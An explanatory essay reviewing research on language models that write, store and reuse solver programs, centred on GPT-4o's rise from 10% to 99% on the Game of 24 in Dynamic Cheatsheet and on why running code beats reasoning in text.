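# Language models that store and reuse solver programs: better reasoning or a substitute for it?

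## What does it mean for a model to replace working by hand with a stored program?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and its prompt, the text it receives before it starts. Models can solve many arithmetic and logic problems by writing out the steps, but for some problems, writing a short program works better. A model that saves such a program and reuses it on problems of the same kind can score far higher without any change to its weights. In the best-known case, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) reported in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* that OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 10% to 99% on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, once it had a Python program to reuse.

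### The puzzle by hand

People have played the Game of 24 with cards in Shanghai since the 1960s. The player gets four whole numbers, usually from 1 to 13, and has to combine them into an expression that equals 24, using each number exactly once. The player can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and put brackets anywhere. Intermediate results can be fractions, but the player can't join digits, such as making 12 from a 1 and a 2.

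Take 7, 7, 8 and 11, an example from Suzgun and colleagues. To see how a model goes about such a puzzle in text, it helps to make it show its failures. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) contains a prompt for this game that forbids code and tools and requires a log of every attempt with its result. An illustrative log for these four numbers might run:

```
7 + 7 + 8 + 11       = 33
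7 + 7 + 8 - 11       = 11
(11 - 7) * 8 - 7     = 25
(11 - 8) * 7 + 7     = 28
(11 - 7) * 7 - 8     = 20
8 * (7 + 7 - 11)     = 24
```

The last line works because 7 + 7 − 11 is 3, and 8 × 3 is 24. The third line misses by one, but getting 25 doesn't help a player find 3 × 8. A practised player tends to work backwards from 24 instead, seeing the 8 and checking whether the other three numbers make 3.

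For a language model, "working by hand" means solving a puzzle this way, in generated text with no program running outside the model. The intermediate steps it writes between question and answer are its chain of thought. On this game, they helped little at first. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, gave GPT-4 a hundred of the harder puzzles. It got 7.3% right when it answered directly and 4.0% when it wrote a chain of three equations first. About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first step, such as "4 + 9". The model cannot erase a bad first step, so it can only write that the step was bad and start again, which uses more tokens.

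A prompt can teach a more orderly search. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) uses worked examples that list, after each move, the remaining numbers and what they can make. In the example with 14, 8, 8 and 2, after 14 − 8 = 6, the line for 8 / 2 lists the remaining 6 and 4, then the results of combining them: 10, 2 and finally 24. The same prompt tells the model to avoid steps that give a negative number or a fraction. This is a sensible way to shorten the search, but a model that follows it can't solve some puzzles, such as 3, 3, 8, 8, whose solution, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), goes through a fraction.

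### The same puzzle as a program

The program below is a brute-force search, meaning that it tries every candidate answer until one passes a check. It does not judge which moves are promising.

```python
from fractions import Fraction
from itertools import permutations

def build(nums):
    if len(nums) == 1:
        yield Fraction(nums[0]), str(nums[0])
    for i in range(1, len(nums)):
        for a, s in build(nums[:i]):
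            for b, t in build(nums[i:]):
                yield a + b, f"({s} + {t})"
                yield a - b, f"({s} - {t})"
                yield a * b, f"({s} * {t})"
                if b != 0:
                    yield a / b, f"({s} / {t})"

def solve(nums):
    for order in permutations(nums):
        for value, text in build(order):
            if value == 24:
                return text

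print(solve([7, 7, 8, 11]))
```

The two import lines load a type for exact fractions and a function that lists every ordering of a set of items. The function `build` takes numbers in a fixed order and produces every expression they can form, each as a pair of its value and its readable text. A single number produces only itself. For a longer sequence, the `for i` loop splits it in two at each possible place. The next two lines call `build` again on the left and right parts, and the four `yield` lines combine a left value `a` with a right value `b` using each of the four operations. The test `if b != 0` skips division by zero.

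The function `solve` then checks every expression for each order of the four numbers and returns the first one whose value is exactly 24. If it returns nothing, the puzzle has no solution. For 7, 7, 8, 11 the program prints `((7 + (7 - 11)) * 8)`, the same answer in a different arrangement, on its 531st try. *PEA* (2025) gives general names to the three parts of such a program: a predicate (the check against 24), an enumeration (`build`) and an aggregation (`solve`, which applies the check to the list).

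Exact fractions matter because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds 8 ÷ 3, so the solution for 3, 3, 8, 8 comes out slightly below 24 and fails the check. *24 Game Solver* (Sodhi, 2024) describes a program that missed this puzzle until its author removed a rounding error. Allowing a small tolerance also works. In *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024), a model wrote a check that accepts any result within 0.001 of 24.

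How much does the program search? Four numbers have 4! = 24 orders. Three operations sit between them, with four choices for each, which makes 4³ = 64. And there are five ways to bracket four items in a row: ((ab)c)d, (a(bc))d, (ab)(cd), a((bc)d) and a(b(cd)). The product is

24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, apply the same formula to six numbers and get 30,965,760, about four thousand times as many as for four, so brute force is practical here partly because the puzzle is small. Other authors report lower figures for four numbers because they count different things. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives 1,152 paths, the number that results from picking a pair of numbers and one of four operations at each step. Katz and colleagues count the start and every set of numbers left after a move, treating a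 − b and b − a as separate moves, and get at most 4,573.

A model would need roughly 140,000 to 510,000 tokens to write out all 7,680 expressions, and 10,000 to 36,000 to get as far as the 531st. These crude estimates assume 18 to 67 tokens per expression, because Yao and colleagues report that a hundred direct answers from GPT-4 took about 1,800 tokens and a hundred three-step chains about 6,700. No sensible search in text would try every expression. The tree search that Yao and colleagues built keeps only the five most promising positions at each step, and it solved 74% of the hundred puzzles at 5,500 generated tokens per puzzle. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reached 81% on the same hundred with a token usage of 15,300. Both methods still missed puzzles, while the program above solves all of them and a model has to write its few hundred tokens only once.

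### Four acts

A code interpreter, a program outside the model, runs the code the model writes and returns the output. In Suzgun and colleagues' set-up, the prompt encourages the model to write Python and to add "EXECUTE CODE!" after the code to have it run.

When an interpreter is available, solving a puzzle has four parts. The model (or somebody) has to find the method, which for this game means noticing that one can try everything. It then has to write the method as code and recognise when the code fits a new problem. Finally, the steps have to be executed.

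Systems differ in who or what performs each of these acts. The prompt in *PEA* describes the full method, including the function names, so the model only has to write the code. Katz and colleagues also chose a search method before asking a model to write two parts of it, a function that lists the possible next moves and one that tests for 24. A model can also execute a search itself, without an interpreter. Nwadike and colleagues trained a very small model to write out whole searches for a six-number variant of the game, with the word BACK wherever it returns to an earlier position. After training, 96% of its arithmetic steps were legal, but only 71% of its final expressions reached the target.

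Recognition is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a run of a hundred Game of 24 puzzles, all similar in form, hardly tests it. If one rule changed, say to let the player join digits together, the program above would still run without an error but would sometimes report no solution where one exists. Running the program in an interpreter doesn't prevent this. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter runs a program as written even when the program is wrong, so a mistake in stating the problem carries through to the answer.

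### From one program per problem to a program that stays

The idea of having an interpreter run a model's program is older than the idea of storing that program for reuse. Two papers from November 2022 made running programs this way a standard technique, called program-aided prompting. One of them, *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), puts a handful of worked examples in the prompt, with solutions written in Python. In one example, a man with five tennis balls buys two cans of three, and the code sets `tennis_balls = 5` and `bought_balls = 2 * 3` and adds them. The examples leave out the final answers because the interpreter computes them. The model then writes a new program for the actual question.

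On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Codex (an OpenAI model for code) solved 65.6% with a chain of thought and 72.0% with programs. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits, the chain-of-thought score fell to 23.1%, while the program score fell only to 61.2%. They also compared 25 chains of thought with and without the large numbers. In 16 cases the steps were worded almost identically, and the model had the right plan but got the sums wrong.

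Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, found an average gain of around 12% over chain of thought across eight sets of mathematical and financial questions. When the prompt held no examples, the model sometimes still worked by hand inside the program, writing its reasoning as comments, which the interpreter ignores. They had to make the comment sign less likely in order to get code.

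*Code to Think, Think to Code* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classes PAL and Program of Thoughts as "single execution" and traces later work that interleaves code with explanation or feeds results back to the model. Both methods use a program for one question and then discard it. That is reasonable for word problems, where each question needs its own few lines, but wasteful for the Game of 24, where one program answers every puzzle. A program that handles every instance of one class of problems is a solver.

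Katz and colleagues showed that a single solver can handle many puzzles. They had a model write the two functions five times, which took about two exchanges each time for the function that lists the moves, and ran each version in a plain search. Every version solved all 1,361 solvable puzzles in a collection of 1,362 and correctly reported that the last had no solution. The whole collection took between 3.6 and 6.9 seconds, about as long as one reply from GPT-4.

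In that experiment, the researchers kept the program and decided when to use it. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, the model does both. Its memory is text that persists between problems and goes into the prompt for the next one. For each puzzle, the same model, under different instructions, also revises this text by keeping, correcting or discarding parts of it. A stored solver is one that the model wrote earlier and finds again in its memory. Direct reuse means that a stored function appears in the solution to a later problem. Tool-making systems, which build up libraries of functions, are also designed for direct reuse. Suzgun and colleagues also ran an empty-memory condition, with the same instructions and interpreter but nothing stored, to separate the effect of storage from that of having an interpreter.

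They call the result test-time learning and say the model's problem-solving skills adapt as it goes. The gain can also be described more modestly, as a substitution in which a stored procedure does work the model would otherwise do by reasoning. The model's weights are the same after the hundredth puzzle as before the first, so without the memory and the interpreter, GPT-4o would play as badly as it did at the start.

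Whether the model has become better at reasoning or has stopped needing to reason about a puzzle depends largely on which of the four acts count as reasoning. Chen and colleagues use the word for expressing the steps of a solution and call the rest computation. By that definition, a model that invents a solver has reasoned well and delegated only the computation. This is harder to accept for the Game of 24, which Yao and colleagues chose because it requires search and planning, since the interpreter takes over the search. Once the solver is in memory, the model no longer has to find the method or write the code either. For each further puzzle, it only has to recognise the game and run the code again.

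## How did GPT-4o go from 10% to 99% on the Game of 24?

GPT-4o wrote its own solver program near the start of a run of a hundred puzzles, and its prompt included that program from then on. Suzgun and colleagues consider this one of the best illustrations that a model with a memory can learn while it works. Their control runs support part of that interpretation. But their prompts, and an earlier result on the same hundred puzzles, suggest that GPT-4o may mostly have needed a hint to write a program.

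### How a solution gets into memory

Suzgun and colleagues call the model the generator when it answers a puzzle and the curator when it revises the memory. With xᵢ for the puzzle, Mᵢ for the memory and yᵢ for the answer, one round of the cumulative variant is:

```
yᵢ   = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)
Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)
```

The first line produces the answer to puzzle i, and the second produces the memory for puzzle i + 1.

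The curator isn't given the correct answers, so the model that wrote a solution also has to judge whether to keep it. This check is weak in most subjects, but it suits the Game of 24 because anyone can verify a solution by evaluating the expression, and a brute-force solver does this before it prints anything.

The curator's prompt tells the model to write a compact collection of strategies, with reusable code as the first section. Under these instructions, the model should drop details that matter only to one problem, count how often each entry has helped, and stay within about 2,000 to 2,500 words. It rewrites the whole memory each time, so anything it leaves out is lost. Sometimes the model wrote that the previous content was "preserved" instead of copying it.

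To use a stored program, the model has to write the code out again in its answer, with the new numbers, and have the interpreter run it.

The second variant adds retrieval and changes the order:

```
Rᵢ = Retr(xᵢ, earlier puzzles with their answers, k)
Mᵢ = Cur(Mᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, Rᵢ)
yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)
```

Here Retr picks the k earlier puzzles most similar to the new one, along with the model's answers, right or wrong. It measures similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts. Suzgun and colleagues set k to 3. The curator then sees the new puzzle in its prompt and revises the memory before the model answers.

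After a hundred puzzles under this variant, GPT-4o's memory contained an entry headed "Game 24 Solver Strategy". The entry contained the rules, a recommendation to use "brute force or systematic trial-and-error", a worked example that solves 6, 8, 8, 12 as 6 × ((8 + 8) − 12), and Python code. The model, which keeps its own usage counts, had recorded 99 uses of the entry. Suzgun and colleagues compared successive versions of the memory word by word and found that it changed little after the first few puzzles.

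### The scores

The study has three controls for this puzzle. The baseline is a short prompt with the question and an answer format. The empty-memory condition uses the full generator prompt, with the words "(empty cheatsheet)" in place of the memory. Raw retrieval pastes the three most similar earlier puzzles and their answers into the prompt, with no curator to sort them.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also includes a second task, filling in the missing operators in equations such as 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6. Suzgun and colleagues compiled 250 of these equations.

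| Condition | Game of 24, GPT-4o | Game of 24, Claude | Equations, GPT-4o | Equations, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 12 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| Empty memory | 19 | 10 | 88.0 | 56.4 |
| Raw retrieval | 6 | 11 | 100 | 60.4 |
| Cumulative memory | 93 | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Retrieval with curation | 99 | 14 | 99.2 | 97.8 |

(One of these numbers must be slightly off, since 97.8% of 250 is 244.5 equations.)

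Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain on the Game of 24 comes between the second row and the last two. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that memory is the main cause, which seems right within their set-up, but it doesn't follow that memory made the model better at finding the method.

A model that writes a working solver only once in every five or ten puzzles can still score above 90%, as long as it keeps the first one. For a rough calculation, suppose that GPT-4o has the same 19% chance on every puzzle as in the empty-memory condition, that each success comes from a working solver, and that a stored solver never fails. The model would then miss an average of about four puzzles (0.81 ÷ 0.19) before its first solver, and score about 96%. If ten of the nineteen successes were instead calculations by hand, as in the baseline, and only nine came from code, it would miss an average of nine puzzles (0.81 ÷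 0.09) and score about 91%. The cumulative variant's 93% lies between the two.

A score of 99% allows only one miss, so the solver probably appeared within the first puzzle or two. That could be luck, or it could be because the second variant changed the order of steps. In that variant, the curator reads the first puzzle before the generator does and is instructed to store useful code, so it may have written a solver before the model had answered anything.

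Raw retrieval had an odd result, scoring 6% on the Game of 24 and 100% on the equations. This is probably because it gives the model its own earlier answers to copy, and those are only as good as its usual work. GPT-4o got 88% of the equations right with no memory, so three earlier answers would normally include good ones. On the Game of 24, they would normally be three failed calculations. A curator can pick out the one good answer among many bad ones, but retrieval by similarity can't do this when all the questions look alike.

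Claude's scores on the Game of 24 stayed low because the model kept calculating by hand, so the curator had no solver to store. The memory can preserve a method, but the model still has to find it. On the equations, Claude found a routine that it could store, and its accuracy under the same prompts rose from 56.4% with an empty memory to 100% with the cumulative one.

### Equations: most of the gain before anything was stored

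Suzgun and colleagues describe the equations as a repeat of the Game of 24, in which the models soon found a routine, stored it and reused it. This fits Claude's scores but fits GPT-4o's less well. GPT-4o gained 50 points between the baseline and the cumulative memory, but it had already gained 38 of them with an empty memory. With instructions and an interpreter, it solved most of the equations afresh each time. Memory then removed most of the remaining errors.

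*Dynamic Ledger*, a later Stanford course project by Gu, Liu and Yen-Ko with Suzgun as mentor, found nearly the same split when it tested GPT-4o on 250 problems from this task. (It describes the task as balancing chemical equations, but the original is plain arithmetic.) GPT-4o scored 47.2% at baseline, 83.2% with an empty memory and 94.4% with a cumulative memory. In both studies, about three quarters of the gain came before the model had stored anything.

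Their own system replaces the single text with a small database. Each entry has an identifier, a strategy, and an example of the problem it came from. The system runs separate similarity searches on the strategies and the problems. The curator creates, updates or deletes single entries instead of rewriting everything. The system scored 100% on the equations.

Gu and colleagues designed it this way because useful entries get lost in a long memory. When they put fifty irrelevant entries next to one correct strategy, accuracy fell by 29.8%. We would have learned more about solvers from a test on the Game of 24, but they didn't include the puzzle.

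### Advice and formulas

On the other tasks in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, no single program could answer every question, and the memory filled up with other material. The AIME is a US high-school mathematics competition in which each problem takes a different idea to solve. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 science questions that experts can answer but other people usually can't. The last column below gives the better result from the two variants with a curator.

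| Task and model | Baseline | Empty memory | Best with curated memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2020–24, Claude | 6.7 | 30.1 | 40.6 |
| AIME 2020–24, GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Claude | 59.6 | 60.1 | 68.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o | 57.1 | 57.1 | 58.1 |

After twenty problems from the 2024 AIME, Claude's memory contained a "Systematic Problem Analysis Framework" with a count of 20. Its steps include stating the requirements clearly, listing the theorems that apply, breaking the problem into parts and considering edge cases. Another entry recommends checking solutions in more than one way. Both entries are general advice that may help, but they aren't code that an interpreter can run.

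Claude solved 7 of these 30 problems at baseline and 15 with the cumulative memory, which is the basis for the statement that its accuracy more than doubled. With the instructions and the interpreter but an empty memory, it solved 11, so half of the improvement came from those two additions. Suzgun and colleagues also let Claude answer three times and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise its score, so more attempts alone don't explain the improvement.

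Memory barely helped GPT-4o on the larger AIME set. The increase from 24.1% to 24.8% is one problem out of 133, and the cumulative variant scored 20.3%, lower than the empty memory.

Claude's GPQA result is perhaps the study's best evidence that memory can be useful for more than storing programs. Instructions and an interpreter made almost no difference on GPQA, while retrieval with curation added 17 correct answers. On physics questions from another test, MMLU-Pro, Claude's score rose from 74% to 82%, and its memory for that test held short reference guides to physical and engineering principles. Even with a formula in the prompt, the model still has to decide whether it applies and work through it.

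These gains are a tenth the size of the gain on the Game of 24, though, and GPT-4o didn't show them. Its engineering score on the same test fell from 53.2% to 44.0% with the cumulative memory.

### Who thought of the program?

The baseline prompt doesn't mention code. All the other conditions share a long prompt with a programming section, which begins "When coding is required" and explains how to get Python code run. That prompt also includes instructions to plan and to check the work. The increase from 10% to 19% on the Game of 24 therefore coincides with several changes, of which the interpreter is only one.

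The step from 19 to 93 is a better test of memory, but it is flawed too. The conditions with a curated memory include a curator whose prompt contains repeated requests for algorithms and reusable code snippets. The empty-memory condition has no such requests. A model told to reread its own failed calculation and extract something general from it might well write a program that the answer didn't contain. Part of the gap may come from this second request for code, and only the rest from keeping the result.

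*Dynamic Cheatsheet* lacks two obvious controls. One would have GPT-4o write a brute-force program for each puzzle and save nothing between puzzles. The other would include a finished solver in the prompt from the first puzzle on. None of the paper's prompts mentions brute force, so GPT-4o did come up with that method itself.

The closest substitute is an experiment from a year earlier by one of the same researchers. In *Meta-Prompting*, Suzgun and Kalai (2024) gave GPT-4 the same hundred puzzles. One copy of the model acts as a conductor and writes instructions for "experts", which are further copies that see only those instructions. Nothing carries over from one puzzle to the next. In one version, the conductor's prompt also offers an "Expert Python" that can write and run code, and suggests using it "especially for computational tasks".

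| GPT-4 on the hundred puzzles | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 11 |
| Several personas in one conversation | 25 |
| Conductor and experts, no Python | 11 |
| Conductor and experts, with Python | 67 |

The panel of experts gained 56 points with Python, but without it did no better than a single instruction to think step by step. Suzgun and Kalai describe a run on 6, 11, 12 and 13 in which an expert proposed a wrong solution, a second expert rejected it, and the conductor then asked for a program. Another expert fixed an error in the first script before running it.

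An older model with no memory reached 67% on puzzles where GPT-4o, with an interpreter and an empty memory, reached 19%. The offer of Python isn't the only difference between the two set-ups, since the conductor can also ask for corrections over several rounds. Still, the result suggests that GPT-4o didn't need memory to get far beyond 19%. A more explicit suggestion to use code would probably have taken it most of the way to 99%.

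Memory may account for much of the rest. A model that writes a new solver for every puzzle can make a mistake each time. In the conductor's runs with Python, GPT-4 reported nine times that it had found no solution, although every puzzle had one. If a solver that has already worked stays in the prompt, the model can reuse it and avoid most of that risk.

A more direct approach is to ask for one solver and run it on every puzzle. In *Meta Prompting for AI Systems*, a different work despite the similar name, Zhang, Yuan and Yao (2023) had a model write a single Python program and ran it on 1,362 puzzles. They report a 100% success rate, but say the total needs rechecking against the individual outputs and warn that a careless check would count a failure message as a solution. That warning seems apt, because the collection Katz and colleagues used, which also has 1,362 puzzles, includes an unsolvable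 one. Even if the total is off by a puzzle or two, the result agrees with that of Katz and colleagues.

Suzgun and colleagues can fairly reply that whoever tells a model to write a brute-force solver already knows that brute force will work. Their generator prompt is the same for physics questions and puzzles, so GPT-4o had to discover that this task suited a program. Dynamic Cheatsheet shows that a model can make such a discovery without a hint about the particular task and then store it for reuse. The 80-point difference between the score with an empty memory and the best score is a poor measure of that ability's value, because a single sentence in the prompt might have closed much of the gap.

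### Other models, and the cost

Smaller models gained less from memory. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o-mini scored 16.7% at baseline, 20.0% with an empty memory and 13.3% with either curated variant. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved from 10.0% to 26.7% with an empty memory and to 36.7% with the cumulative one. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the weak results to small models producing too few good solutions to store and having trouble finding and applying what a long memory contains. Faulty entries can also spread errors to later problems.

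However, their results for small models cover only the AIME and GPQA, so they don't show whether GPT-4o-mini could find a Game of 24 solver or use one from GPT-4o, which is easier than competition mathematics. Their attempts to transfer memories from larger models to smaller ones had mixed results.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which write long chains of thought before they answer, showed "minimal or inconsistent improvements". The study gives no scores for them, but attributes the weak results to the models' limited ability to produce reliable strategies and to solutions that were "far too verbose and long". The second reason is easier to believe, since these models do well on mathematics, and condensing many pages of trial and error is harder for a curator than reading a short script.

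Claude used more tokens with memory than without it in the only counts Suzgun and colleagues publish, although they also argue that memory saves tokens because a model needn't rediscover a method. On the 2024 AIME, Claude averaged 370 tokens at baseline, 494 with an empty memory, 1,035 with retrieval and curation, and 1,831 with the cumulative memory.

The Game of 24 may support their argument better, since a short program replaces a long search, but they give no counts for it. Even there, the model writes the solver out again for every puzzle, and the curator rewrites the memory. Zhang and colleagues generated their program only once, using about 8,000 tokens, or roughly six per puzzle.

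### The 10% in its time

A score of 10% was normal for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without help. *MDToC* (2025), a study of prompting methods, also reports that GPT-4o scored 10% on the Game of 24 when given only the question, 9% with chain-of-thought prompting and 18% with five worked examples.

The same model did far better with a search in text. It reached 88% with Tree of Thoughts and 90% with Graph of Thoughts, a related method. It also reached 90% with the method introduced in *MDToC*, which checks and repairs intermediate expressions. None of these methods needs the model to write a program, but they aren't quite working by hand either. In a tree search like that of Yao and colleagues, a program outside the model keeps track of the positions and calls the model for each step. The model proposes the moves, does the arithmetic and judges which positions look promising.

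GPT-4o could already solve about nine in ten puzzles using a search procedure that someone else had written. Dynamic Cheatsheet raised this to 99% with a procedure that the model wrote itself, and the model no longer had to judge positions.

Older models could also solve more puzzles in text than their single answers suggested. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 try each puzzle a hundred times, it found at least one right answer for 33% of the puzzles by answering directly and for 49% by using chain of thought. Repeated attempts also inflate some of the newer results. The 81% reported in *Caterpillar of Thoughts* is the share of puzzles solved in at least one of two runs.

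Models that reason at length now carry out much of this search inside a single answer. *ReJump* (2025) shows DeepSeek R1 working on 2, 8, 10, 10 with no outside program managing the search. The model tries 10 − 10, then 8 × 2 with various uses of the tens, then 100 divided by 6. Eventually it factors 24 as 3 × 8 and makes the 3 from 2 + 10 ÷ 10, working backwards from the target as practised players do.

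By 2026, prompting alone seems to be enough to roughly match GPT-4o's best score. *MIRAGE* (2026), a method that has a model approach a problem from one or more chosen perspectives, reports 99.2% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with an average of 1.13 perspectives per puzzle. The puzzles come from a different collection, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable. But if Gemini ran no code, as the method's design suggests, it solved the puzzles in text, while GPT-4o reached a similar score only with a solver stored in its memory.

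Researchers still use the puzzle for other purposes. *ARBOR* (2026), a study of where long chains of thought go wrong, uses a prompt that doesn't mention code and requires a check of every answer. The prompt's worked example is 3, 3, 8, 8, whose solution involves a fraction. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reuses Suzgun and Kalai's hundred puzzles to test agents that refine their strategies over repeated attempts. If a model already solves nearly all of these puzzles in text, a stored solver could save tokens but could hardly raise the score.

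## Why does running a program beat working by hand?

GPT-4o's stored solver was useful because an interpreter ran it. In most experiments that separate writing code from running it, nearly all of the gain comes from running it. The evidence is weaker for the strongest models, and reliable execution is possible without an interpreter.

### Small errors over many steps

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, 1,000 steps all succeed about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the task length H at which the success rate drops to s:

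H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore manage tasks ten times as long.

The formula also holds only if accuracy stays constant and the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Each turn requires only a lookup and an addition, with no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

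Some of this decline came from the models' own earlier mistakes. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the conversation, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. Larger models had the same problem. Models that write a long chain of thought before each answer didn't, and they could also do far more steps in a single turn. Given many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in roughly 9,800 steps. These results are from September 2025, and newer models may well do better, but one line of Python does the same sum without error.

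Compounding error explains mistakes in a running total better than it explains failures in a search. One bad addition makes every later total wrong, but in the Game of 24, an arithmetic mistake on a wrong expression usually does no harm because the model would have rejected that expression anyway. A mistake matters only if it makes a wrong expression appear to equal 24 or a right one appear not to. In the GPT-4 chains that had already failed after one step, the cause was a bad choice of move, since one step is too few for errors to compound.

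Reliable execution helps less directly here. A player who can check only a few dozen expressions has to choose them well, but an interpreter can check thousands in a moment, so the player can use a method that requires no judgement.

### The same code, simulated and run

When a model with an interpreter beats one without, it has both written code instead of prose and had a computer run that code. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) added an intermediate condition, in which the model writes a program, works through it in text as if it were the computer, and gives an answer. The researchers then ran the same program in Python and compared the results.

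They used 40 tasks with answers that a program can check, including long arithmetic, sorting, paths through graphs and hard optimisation problems such as the travelling salesman. Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times each. The pooled results were:

| Condition | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in language, code forbidden | 17.21 |
| Code written, then simulated in text | 17.37 |
| The same code run in Python | 48.84 |

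Writing code without running it made a difference of 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.61, so any real effect is very small. Running the code added 31.47 points, with an interval from 29.20 to 33.71.

Models working in text rarely got the right answer by noticing a bug in their program, which an interpreter can't do. Simulation succeeded where Python failed in 1.61% of cases, and Python succeeded where simulation failed in 33.08%. The difference is the 31.47-point gap. These figures also imply that when a model's program gave the right answer, the model's own simulation of it went wrong about two times in three.

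Python still failed on half of the problems. Excluding answers in an unusable format, about 70% of these failures came from programs that ran normally but returned a wrong answer. The rest had syntax errors, crashed or ran out of time. Better execution would not fix these failures, because the model made its mistake when it wrote the program.

Every condition, including Python, scored zero on ten of the benchmark's 40 tasks. These tasks include sorting, which Python does with a built-in function, so the zeros may reflect how the benchmark posed the questions or checked the answers. But the ten tasks account for fewer than a tenth of the problems, and running code produced large gains elsewhere, including a rise in accuracy from 16.8% to 69.7% on the hard optimisation and routing problems.

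A bigger limitation is the choice of models. Codestral, Mixtral-8x22B, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Flash were not the strongest of their time, and weak models are the ones most likely to lose their place in a long simulation. Tong and colleagues also ran two stronger models on a subset of 350 problems:

| Model | Language (%) | Code simulated (%) | Code run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
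| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7 | 73.4 | 77.5 |

GPT-5.4 follows the same pattern with a smaller gap. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to contradict it, since writing code and simulating it added 21 points and running it added only 4 more. But these percentages are based on very different numbers of answers, with 330 for language, 158 for simulation and 138 for Python. If we count every missing answer as wrong, language scores highest at 50%, followed by simulation at 33% and Python at 31%. So we can't conclude much from the Claude result either way. The more reliable GPT-5.4 result suggests that the advantage of running code shrinks as models get better at following a procedure in text, at least on problems of this size.

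### Keeping the program but losing the interpreter

With longer problems, strong models fail too. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a task that can be made as long as one likes without changing the method. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.)

The task is to reconstruct a hidden Boolean circuit, a formula whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. The circuit is a list of terms. Each term has its own switch and uses three of twelve shared inputs. A term equals 1 only when its switch and all three of its inputs are 1. The circuit's output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise.

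At depth g, the model gets the first g terms and 32 rows of example inputs and outputs. In every row, the next term's switch is on and all later switches are off. The model has to name the next term's three inputs. A random guess among the 220 possible answers is right 0.45% of the time.

To solve it, the model works out for each row whether an odd or even number of the known terms equal 1, and compares this with the row's output. If the number is odd but the output is 0, the next term must also be 1 to make the total even, so its three inputs must all be 1 in that row. After enough rows like this, only three inputs have been 1 every time.

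The steps don't get harder with depth, but there are more of them. At depth 255, the model has to go through 32 × 255 = 8,160 terms, although about half of them are switched off. A single mistake can make the result for a whole row wrong.

Koplow and colleagues tested OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, both at high reasoning effort:

| Depth | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
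|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's requests at depth 255 with code failed because the server was overloaded. Even if those count as wrong, its score is 88%, compared with 1% without code. Sol's perfect score at depth 15 suggests that it had a correct method but couldn't carry it out for long enough. The test doesn't show where between depths 15 and 127 the score begins to collapse.

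A model with an interpreter can run code, but it also writes its method down precisely, sees the output and has a chance to revise. To find out which of these matters, Koplow and colleagues took the interpreter away partway through. They let two smaller models, the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Thinking, solve a step at depth 31 with code. They kept the whole exchange in the prompt, including the successful program and its output, and told each model it could no longer run anything. Then they supplied new examples for the next step, at depth 32, and allowed a first answer and up to three revisions.

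Both models fell to chance even with a working method in front of them in exact form. Out of 500 trials per attempt, the 4-billion-parameter model got one right (0.2%) on its first attempt and none after its revisions. The 30-billion-parameter model stayed at two (0.4%).

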